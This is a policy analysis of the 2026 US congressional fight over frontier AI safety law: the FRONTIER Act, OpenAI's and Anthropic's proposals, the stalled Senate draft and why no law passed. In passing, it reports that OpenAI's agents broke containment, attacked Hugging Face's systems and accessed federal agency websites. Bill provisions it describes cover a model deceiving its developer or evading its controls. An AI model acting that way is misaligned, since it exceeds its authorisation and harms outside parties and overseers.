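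His main argument against the draft was that it would block future state laws. States had passed frontier laws while Congress had passed none, and if models became more dangerous between 2027 and 2029, states would probably want to do more. Supporters could answer that preemption would end after three years while the federal rules stayed. But companies would spend those years lobbying to extend preemption, and Congress might leave the 2026 rules in place long after they had become inadequate.

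Supporters of preemption also thought they would have to make concessions. Andy Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise. If he is right, safety groups that reject every form of preemption lose their best chance to get federal rules in return for accepting some preemption. But waiting may get them better terms, as it did between 2025 and 2026.

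The draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A House Democratic commission on AI said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Even Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who joined in releasing the draft, called it only "an encouraging first step" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

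### The FRONTIER Act changes the trade

Once the sponsors split the draft into smaller bills, the frontier rules had to attract support on their own. Obernolte, Trahan and the four members who had joined them in June introduced those rules as the FRONTIER Act on July 23.

The new bill would take far fewer powers from the states, but it had no three-year limit, so they could regain those powers only if Congress changed the law. It would bar states from regulating developers on three subjects: public disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. They could not require developers to get approval before releasing a model on the grounds that it poses catastrophic risks. They could still pass laws to protect children from AI, and could probably make developers liable for disasters, as the Future of Life Institute's model bills would.

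The main preemption clause forbids state rules that impose "new substantive obligations," but the bill doesn't define "new." California could argue that its duties, which took effect months before the bill was introduced, are not new. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three existing frontier laws as the clause's targets, so the sponsors presumably meant to override them. A committee could settle this by deleting "new." It would also need to correct several cross-references, because the bill numbers its definitions but later cites them by letter.

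In return, the new bill gave the federal government power to stop a model. Under the text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure would work like this:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
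2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
4. The secretary may replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and may renew that order only with a new finding of danger.
5. The developer may challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington.

Courts could not review the provisional order before the final one, except on certain constitutional claims. This process is faster than Anthropic's proposal, which requires a judge to approve an order to halt a model, but it gives officials up to 45 days with little outside check. If courts treated releasing a model as speech, the delay would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*, which required a licensing system to provide prompt court review.

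The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised actions like the one against Fable 5, though an administration could still try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

### Weaker audits, faster reports

The FRONTIER Act divides covered companies into three groups according to their finances over the previous three years.

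| Group | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model and on incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety plan, registration, annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Licensed verifier assesses safeguards at least every six months |

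This closes part of the gap for laboratories without sales, since even a company with no revenue would have to report incidents, though it would not have to publish a safety plan, however much it spent. A company earning $1 billion a year and spending $3 billion would have a safety plan and annual audits, but nobody licensed by the government would have to judge whether the plan was adequate. The June draft would have required such a judgment for any company above the $500 million threshold.

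An assessment would determine whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths. At $13 million a life, which is close to the value the Transportation Department uses, the expected harm is $130 billion. A verifier who expected the model to produce $150 billion in benefits could find the risk acceptable. The bill sets no upper limit on the probability of a disaster and doesn't specify how many years of benefits to count.

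Bullock had complained that the June draft did not clearly penalize a developer for ignoring an auditor's advice. The new bill mostly leaves that problem in place. A very large developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The company could face fines for failing to respond, but the section has no fine for an inadequate response. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours, but a serious risk that was not yet imminent might lead only to another critical report.

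Incident reporting improved, with the deadline falling from 15 days to 72 hours, matching New York and Illinois. The bill lists "loss of control" of a model as an incident and doesn't exempt tests, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, which the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover. The bill also added a model deceiving its own developer to the list of incidents, except in tests designed to provoke deception, and copied the states' requirement for ownership filings.

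The bill dropped the whistleblower clause, although Obernolte also leads the separate House version of Grassley's bill. Losing the clause may do limited damage, because the narrower preemption would probably leave California's stronger whistleblower protections in place. The bill also gave a new under secretary the role planned for CAISI and authorized no money for it. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them, so regulation could not extend the law to a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

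The bill's deadlines support much of ARI's complaint that it would override state law at once while the federal replacement took years. A large developer's first safety plan would be due a year after enactment. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier once the first one with room for new clients was licensed. If that license came nine months after enactment, the first assessment could come as late as month 27. But reports on new models would start immediately, and the system for receiving incident reports would be due within 180 days. The bill would answer the objection, and still trade state laws for federal rules, if it delayed preemption of each kind of state law until the federal replacement was working.

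Fathom, a group that promotes private verification of AI, welcomed the bill as the most complete federal plan yet for outside verification. Rep. Sam Liccardo, the Silicon Valley Democrat, also supported the bill, telling Saxena, "We need to get Jay's legislation done."

### Trahan's floor and the SAFE AI Act

After Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan asked for much more. Her outline of November 19 would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. According to Politico reporting summarized by Lau and colleagues, she also wanted broader reporting of incidents, along with new audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to do much of the work of building its own successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

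A floor would remove most of Bullock's objection, since states could respond to new dangers whenever they wanted. It would also remove most of what preemption's supporters hoped to gain, because a company would again have to follow the strictest rule in each state where it operated, as well as the federal one. Courts would have to decide what counts as stricter. For example, if a state required developers to publish full results from tests for biological weapons, outside researchers could check their work more easily, but the results might also help someone build a weapon.

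Rep. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair the day before Trahan's announcement, also rejects federal rules that would stop states from setting stricter ones. Broadband Breakfast reported that he was drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would set minimum federal standards. Trahan may not need Obernolte's vote in the House, which Democrats are about to control, but she would need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

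Another group of House members already had a Republican partner. On the same day as Trahan's announcement, Reps. Sara Jacobs (D-Calif.), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Va.) published an outline for the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs's office presented it as a broad safety bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer also co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, where he can look for cosponsors. The June fight over the word "development" had shown that advocates would need the legal text before they could compare the bill's terms with the FRONTIER Act's.

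Trahan had not published the text of her revision by November 26 either. There is no sign that the hearing Obernolte wanted in November took place. The last action LegiScan records for the FRONTIER Act is its referral to committee. No December floor vote had been reported by December 4.

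## Bargaining alongside AI companies: the Senate draft of 2026

While House members negotiated over the FRONTIER Act, the companies it would regulate began asking Congress for binding rules of their own design. In May 2025 Sam Altman had told senators that requiring government approval in advance would be "disastrous," but in June 2026 he was on Capitol Hill promoting mandatory government review of new models.

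This made part of the advocates' job easier, because an aide who heard the same warning from OpenAI could no longer dismiss it as a fringe worry. But the advocates also had to explain why a law that AI companies supported might be too weak. The companies also had better access to lawmakers. During his June visit, Altman met Speaker Mike Johnson, Chuck Schumer, Bernie Sanders and House Democrats working on AI, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*.

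### The events that moved opinion

Bullock writes that before Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House had mostly dismissed national security worries about AI and focused on overriding state safety laws. By June, senior officials had discussed licensing, and Trump had signed his order on voluntary testing.

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model on June 12 and lifted the restriction on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The restriction gave companies a self-interested reason to want a statute, since it had kept a leading product off the market for more than two weeks.

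OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had also accessed the websites of three federal agencies, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the Senate's bipartisan bill. The resignation probably mostly sped up work already under way, since Ted Cruz had been considering a July markup of AI bills.

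### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's June blueprint proposed what it called "reverse federalism," in which Congress would adopt the rules that California, New York and Illinois had developed for frontier models, then stop states from regulating the same risks. This was much closer to the safety groups' position than the 2025 moratorium had been. The blueprint also listed loss of control among the risks developers should evaluate. MIRI had tried to get that risk into the Romney bill and failed.

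Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique published by the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. For example, if five companies each submitted a model on the same day, and CAISI had enough staff to test only two within a 30-day deadline, the other three could legally be released without a finished evaluation.

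Khan shares ARI's worry that preemption could arrive years before working federal rules. There is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and the system of certified auditors does not exist yet. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to assess, government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent than a private auditing industry.

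On September 9, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, publicly called for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices urging them to act. Lehane wanted "meaningful action over policy perfection" (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Advocates who had waited three years for a federal law could sympathize. But while Congress can strengthen a weak reporting rule later, a badly written preemption clause could stop states from filling the gap in the meantime.

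### Anthropic's framework and its bill

Anthropic's June framework was closer to what safety groups wanted. It proposed a testing system modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. It also opposed preemption unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the framework's toughest measures.

The draft bill that Anthropic later showed to a few congressional offices was more cautious. It would let a judge halt a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the threat must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Registered evaluators would periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would override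 some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

The October leak put Anthropic on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the bill would leave the public less protected than existing law. He read one clause as stopping states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model, while the bill made a federal order very hard to get. His concern applied to a pending case, in which eight states were suing OpenAI and asking the court to halt further testing of advanced models until the company had adequate safeguards.

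Charlie Bullock called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said no other frontier laboratory had done as much. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because it gave the government almost no power to write detailed rules and did not require auditors to be licensed. He also saw a respectable reason to limit officials' powers, since a president who disliked a particular company could abuse them. Anthropic had reason to fear this, because the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and restricted its models in June.

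Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the bill in a statement. Mowshowitz answered it point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said some members of Congress would not vote for an AI law unless it also limited regulation, so a bill without preemption might not pass. He said the draft preserved state common law on liability, along with laws on child safety and whistleblowers. Calvin's complaint could still hold, because a state could let victims collect damages after a disaster but be unable to stop the model beforehand. Cimino promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

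Mowshowitz objected mainly to the timing. Democrats seemed likely to gain seats in November, so he saw no reason to offer a departing Republican Congress a compromise like July's. A company's opening offer also matters more than an advocate's, because lawmakers may conclude that it would be unreasonable to ask the industry to accept more than Anthropic had offered.

### The draft by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune

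The Senate's own bill had the kind of sponsors that Romney's had lacked. John Thune controlled the floor as majority leader, Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar could bring in Democrats. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reports that Cruz had said he wanted his summer markup to cover bills with a real chance of becoming law. Stan notes that Cruz canceled a markup before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. By September 10, Gold's sources thought the three senators' bill was the only one that could pass before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it within a week.

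The senators never published the text, so its terms are known only through aides, lobbyists and others close to the talks. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also hoped to let the government block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using a model to design a nuclear or biological weapon.

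A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of a developer's precautions and send government auditors to test its products. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable".

If a developer finished a model that could help someone make a pathogen, these terms would let the secretary ask what the developer had done about that risk, send auditors, and perhaps block the release. If the secretary chose not to act, California could not use its own law on that risk. Reports on the draft don't show whether victims could sue for a breach of the duty. If they couldn't, enforcement would depend on the secretary alone.

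The draft's scope was uncertain too. Cruz wrote that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." A bill limited to those risks would not cover another cyberattack like the one on Hugging Face. Safety groups could accept a narrow bill more easily if its preemption were equally narrow, because states could still regulate loss of control.

| | OpenAI's June blueprint | Anthropic's draft bill | Senate draft, as reported in September |
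|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | CAISI before release, plus yearly private compliance audits | Registered evaluators, whom developers could pay | Government auditors possible; details in dispute |
| Power to stop a release | None for CAISI | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government, with a right to challenge it in court |
| State laws displaced | Those on the same frontier safety risks | Some on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Those on certain severe risks |

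### Who commented, and why the talks stalled

According to Gold, both AI laboratories and advocacy groups gave congressional aides comments on the unpublished text. Nobody has publicly identified the groups, and their comments are private. The debate over the House bills is the best guide to what they asked for. In that debate, ARI and Bullock both wanted strong federal rules in return for any preemption. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models, and Stan says the main fight is over who would run the tests.

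Safety groups were at a disadvantage on another document, the White House's voluntary testing framework. In August the White House had shown an outline of it to a handful of technology companies but had not published the details. LaCasse reports that ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led a letter from more than two dozen advocates asking for the details. Without them, the groups could not tell how much a mandatory law would add to what companies had already agreed to do.

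The agreement began to break down almost at once. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11 that negotiators differed over how far the bill should go. Three days later Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign the bill. The senators also had little time, since the House planned to meet for only one more week before the election.

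*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by September 29. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait until after the election. Newsquawk (2026), a financial news service, relayed a Punchbowl News report that the senators had been close to proposing a bill but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold. The sources were unnamed, and Anthropic may have objected that the bill was too weak or too strong. If the report is right, Anthropic helped delay a federal bill even though it was calling for a federal law.

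On November 20, Cruz hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. As of December 4, there were no reports that the three senators had introduced their bill.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump signed an accord with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The Associated Press describes it as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, though it left room for later regulation. A company could therefore dismiss its outside auditor without breaking the law. The signers disagreed about the danger of AI, so they were unlikely to agree to strict terms. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI, according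 to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*.

Opponents of legislation could now cite the accord. Trump said the executives broadly agreed on "self-regulation," with the Justice Department and the FBI in the background. That day Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

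But the accord probably did not stop the Senate bill. Everett and Gold reported the standstill early that morning, before Trump's lunch with the executives, and Johnson had argued against heavy regulation the day before. Pressure for a statute continued afterward. Anthropic kept promoting its bill, members of both parties kept drafting others, and Schumer's office promised comprehensive AI legislation in January. The accord may help advocates, because a company that has publicly accepted outside audits will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them is unworkable.

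### An opening or a cheap way out of state law

On a hopeful reading, the companies changed their minds for good reasons. Their own agents had broken into other organizations' systems, and a developer that slows down alone may lose customers to competitors, but a law would bind those competitors too. On this view, safety groups should accept help from companies that can get a meeting with the Speaker, even if the first bill is imperfect.

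A suspicious reading is that the companies want a federal law in order to override state rules. A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor in June that companies were growing impatient because states were getting ahead of federal preemption. By mid-September California had enacted SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess new frontier models by 2028. A federal law that displaced state rules on outside evaluation could cancel that program before it started. Industry support can also lose a bill votes, because some lawmakers, including Republicans such as Josh Hawley, do not want to give the companies a victory.

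Both readings could be true of the same company, and advocates don't have to determine its motives. They can propose specific clauses and see which ones it resists. The clause that sets when preemption begins is probably the most revealing. If each state law stays in force until its federal replacement is working, a company that mainly wants consistent safety rules would lose little, while one that mainly wants relief from state laws would lose years of relief.

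If the government misses its deadline for evaluating a model, the bill can either make the developer wait or let the release go ahead, as OpenAI proposed. Making the developer wait would let officials stall a company they dislike, so a fair version might let the developer ask a court to end the delay. Auditor licensing is easier to judge, because an honest developer benefits from a rule that keeps its competitors from hiring lax auditors.

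Incident reporting should not depend on the number of deaths. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's threshold for a catastrophe would have excluded the Hugging Face attack. Cimino partly answered this, saying the draft required a report whenever a model broke containment and got into outside systems. But the government still could not have halted the model involved, because the threshold was so high.

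The two sides may disagree less than they seem to about the power to halt a model. Cimino wanted courts to act as quickly as they do in workplace safety emergencies. Mowshowitz pointed out that workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. If Anthropic added that procedure to its bill, Commerce could stop a dangerous model within hours, and the model's developer would get a hearing soon afterward.

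## Why no comprehensive frontier AI law has passed

As of December 4, 2026, Congress had passed no law setting binding safety duties for frontier AI developers in general. The Associated Press reported that day that several bills and drafts were still circulating and that Democrats meant to try again after taking control of Congress in January. The current Congress sits until January 3, so it could still vote on a bill. Broadband Breakfast reported that Rep. Ted Lieu wanted a vote on his AI Kill Switch Act before then. Neither his bill nor the FRONTIER Act is known to have cleared a committee.

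The usual explanations for the failure predict different things. If the cause is that Congress passes few laws of any kind, mild AI bills should fail as often as strict ones. If the cause is company money, bills that companies want should pass. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the state laws on frontier models and the months after the Hugging Face breach allow rough tests of these predictions, but there are too few cases to be conclusive.

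### A Congress that passes little

Green-Lowe wrote that the bills his group had edited failed because "almost nothing passed" out of the 118th Congress of 2023 and 2024. That Congress enacted 274 public laws, down from 362 in the previous Congress, and many of the 274 named post offices or extended existing programs. The 119th Congress won't have a final total until January, but its defense authorization act of December 2025 was its 60th law, while the equivalent act two years earlier was only the 31st. Many of the additional laws, however, were short resolutions canceling Biden-era regulations. The Senate can pass such resolutions by a simple majority, so the pace of ordinary lawmaking may have changed very little.

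Any single bill in Congress is unlikely to pass. Each chamber numbers its bills in order, and the FRONTIER Act was House bill number 9,925, while one of the chip export bills was Senate bill number 5,252. If the 119th Congress also ends up with 274 laws, less than 2 percent of its bills will have become law. State legislatures enact a much larger share of their AI bills. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast.

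This explanation fits the mildest bills well. The Cantwell-Young bill required nothing of developers but died without a floor vote. The eleven House Science Committee bills, the easier parts of the Great American AI Act, had not reached the floor by mid-September either.

But Congress can move quickly on technology when its leaders want to. The same unproductive Congress in which the Romney bill died passed a law ordering TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, which Kraus lists among the AI-related laws of the period. House members introduced it on March 5, 2024. TikTok lobbied hard against it, but leaders attached it to a foreign aid package, and President Biden signed it 50 days after its introduction.

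The TAKE IT DOWN Act is a closer comparison because it went through Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce, the committees that hold several of the main frontier bills. Its sponsors were Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who later negotiated over frontier AI. The Senate passed a first version in December 2024, but the House let it expire. The House then approved a second version by 409 to 2 in April 2025. The bill addressed a harm with identifiable victims, Meta and other platforms supported it, and Melania Trump campaigned publicly for it. Its main requirement was also simple, that platforms remove an intimate image published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. Slow procedure explains why most AI bills die, but some still pass, so it doesn't explain why no frontier bill has.

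### One committee or eight

Divided committee jurisdiction does not appear to be the main obstacle. The Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill, the AI LEAD Act and the Kill Switch Act each went to only one committee, and none is known to have had a committee vote. The Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight committees if it had been filed as a single bill. Saxena reported that splitting the House package got eleven pieces through committee, but committees don't control floor time.

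Divided committee jurisdiction may do more harm by making it hard to agree on a regulator. The FRONTIER Act would assign regulation to the Commerce Department, the Kill Switch Act to the Department of Homeland Security, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill to the Energy Department. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants an independent agency with powers like the Food and Drug Administration's. Each committee chair has a reason to prefer the agency that would bring the bill to their committee.

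Some senators want a committee devoted to AI. On September 29, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On November 19, Colorado's John Hickenlooper put the idea to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate's Democrats (Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen, of Maryland, responded with a plan for a joint committee, which would include House members (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

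Committee leaders were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the incoming Finance chair, wanted to see specifics, and Bernie Sanders, who is expected to chair the labor committee, didn't immediately endorse the idea. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense," WFTV reported. Schumer won the leadership vote on December 1 without saying whether he supported the idea. In the House, Lieu had privately pitched a select committee to Democratic leaders, according to Solender. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, declined in October to rule one out.

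How much the new committee would help depends largely on whether it could write bills. Van Hollen said that his would leave legislation to the existing committees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. It could investigate and attract publicity, but a frontier bill would still have to get through Commerce. A committee that could send its own bills to the floor would help more, but it would anger committee chairs whose support the leaders need.

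In 1977, Speaker Tip O'Neill wanted the House to pass President Carter's energy plan, so he let five committees write their parts of it and had a temporary committee combine them. The House passed the package in under four months. His success suggests that divided jurisdiction is a serious obstacle mainly when leaders don't much want a bill to pass.

### Company money and three state laws

AI companies outspend safety groups many times over, but they have not always got what they asked for. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, the companies' biggest request of 2025, by 99 to 1. Congress has also not passed the kind of federal law that OpenAI and Anthropic asked for in 2026. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

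Companies have been better at weakening bills. CSIS found that newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan all left out one of the most controversial provisions of California's vetoed SB 1047, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. New York also dropped mandatory outside evaluation after fierce opposition. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, according to Rebecca Kern, a reporter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). She expects companies to resist a federal law less if it is modeled on those state laws.

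The three states that enacted frontier laws faced the same companies as Congress, and some of the same small safety groups worked on the bills. So the companies' money and the groups' small size don't make such a law impossible. But in each state, Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, and a simple majority could pass a bill. The state laws also require less than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model.

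One-party control isn't enough by itself. Democrats also run Massachusetts, where CSIS found a similar bill still at an earlier stage in June.

### The White House and the House calendar

Congress passed no frontier AI law in 2023 or 2024, even though the Biden administration asked it to act on AI. President Trump's opposition cannot explain those years, but it explains more of the inaction afterward. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which his wife had promoted, but resisted rules for frontier developers. Around the time of the midterm elections, he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence," according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

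House leaders also declined to act when the pressure was greatest. On September 15, 2026, ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked for immediate action on AI safeguards and pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. The next day, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold a vote. Johnson instead canceled Thursday's votes, which started the recess a day early and left the House out through the election, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

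This shows that Johnson chose not to schedule a vote, but not that Trump was the reason. Johnson had said that Congress should not smother innovation, and that may have been his reason. Leaders of either party also like to avoid difficult votes seven weeks before an election.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was helping to write a frontier bill and would not have needed much persuading to schedule it. But the negotiators already disagreed and had not reached a deal when Trump spoke out against new rules in mid-September. His opposition then made a deal less valuable.

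### Preemption and the temptation to wait

Preemption divides people who otherwise want a federal law. A week after the House discussion draft came out in June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as torn between compromise and sweeping regulation, and reported that a leading House Democrat was undercutting the bipartisan plan. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026), an advocate at the Alliance for Secure AI, warned that the fight could block rules with much broader support. He wanted Congress to judge a bill by whether it improved oversight, even if it left some questions about state authority open. He also thought the fear of 50 conflicting state laws was exaggerated, because the leading states were building on one another's work.

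Preemption does not appear to be the main obstacle, because bills without it have done no better. The AI LEAD Act has stalled even though it expressly lets states pass stronger protections, and the Romney bill died before preemption became the central fight in Congress.

Leaving preemption out can also lose votes, because many companies and Republicans want it in return for federal rules. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's own assumptions. Even a member of Congress who believed only a tenth of it would have a reason to resist a federal floor.

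Opponents of preemption have also gained by waiting, since the House draft of June 2026 offered them much more than the attempts of 2025. Kern thinks Democrats may now hold out for stronger safeguards instead of accepting concessions negotiated under a Republican majority. Their position could keep improving, because Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. But the same president is still in office, so another year of waiting may improve the drafts without producing a law.

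### Small groups and public attention

The Center for AI Policy averaged about six full-time staff and closed a year before the incidents of 2026. The remaining groups disagree about what to ask for. In the first week of December, a new organization called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law. Nat Purser's institute wants Congress to require audits while development continues.

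These differences probably make it harder for an aide to say what "the safety community" wants. But there is no documented case of a frontier bill losing a vote or a sponsor because safety groups disagreed. A larger movement might have had a bill ready in 2023 and kept an experienced team together until 2026. By September 2026, though, Congress had several complete bills, and more drafting help would not have gotten them a vote.

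Low attention is a better explanation for the early years, when Green-Lowe's group kept meeting aides who had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame Schumer for holding his nine AI forums of 2023 in private. They argue that this left the press and the public with little understanding of the proposals or why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Open forums might have gotten more coverage, but Congress also passed no frontier law after the Judiciary Committee's public hearings on AI that year.

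By fall 2026, the public was paying attention to AI. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, including 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans. Because the question combined AI with data centers, some of these voters were probably thinking about their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. The members they elected have not taken office yet, so it's too early to know what effect this attention will have.

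### What remained after the breach

Solender notes that big bipartisan laws now tend to follow crises. One of his examples is the 2022 gun safety law, which President Biden signed 32 days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. By December 4, 2026, 136 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, Congress had not passed a comprehensive frontier AI law. The table compares the main obstacles over time.

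| Obstacle | 2023–24 | September–December 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 votes for cloture | Neither party had them | Neither party had them | Democrats need four Republicans |
| Floor leaders | Schumer held no vote on the bills that cleared committee | Johnson declined to act; Thune was helping draft a bill | Schumer's office promises comprehensive legislation |
| President | Biden wanted legislation | Trump opposed new rules | Trump can veto |
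| Preemption | Not yet the central dispute | Divided supporters of a federal law | Unresolved |
| AI companies | OpenAI asked for licensing; others objected | OpenAI and Anthropic asked for federal rules | Likely to bargain over terms |
| Public attention | Low | High | Still high just after the election |

The breach drew public attention, and the companies' appeals weakened the argument that any binding rule would ruin the industry. Neither changed the president's mind or settled the terms of a bill.

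The breach also differed from the Uvalde shooting in that nobody died. Rep. Sam Liccardo complained to Saxena that Congress was again waiting for documented harm, as it had with social media. If he's right, a deadly incident might produce a law quickly, but sponsors would have little time to fix its drafting errors.

### Ranking the explanations

The ranking covers the whole period since 2023.

| Rank | Explanation | What it blocks | Main reason for the rank |
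|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Congress passes few laws | Any bill | Fits every year and even the mildest AI bills |
| 2 | The White House and House leaders resisted new rules | Frontier bills since 2025 | Johnson scheduled no vote when pressure was greatest |
| 3 | Supporters disagreed over preemption and other terms | Mainly frontier bills | Senate talks faltered even with Thune involved |
| 4 | Aides and voters paid little attention | Frontier bills until 2026 | Plausible at first, but attention rose and no law followed |
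| 5 | Companies outspent advocates | Any bill affecting a rich industry | Companies weakened bills but lost major fights |
| 6 | Committees shared jurisdiction | Any broad bill | Bills sent to one committee also stalled |
| 7 | Safety groups were small and divided | Frontier bills | Small groups helped pass state laws |

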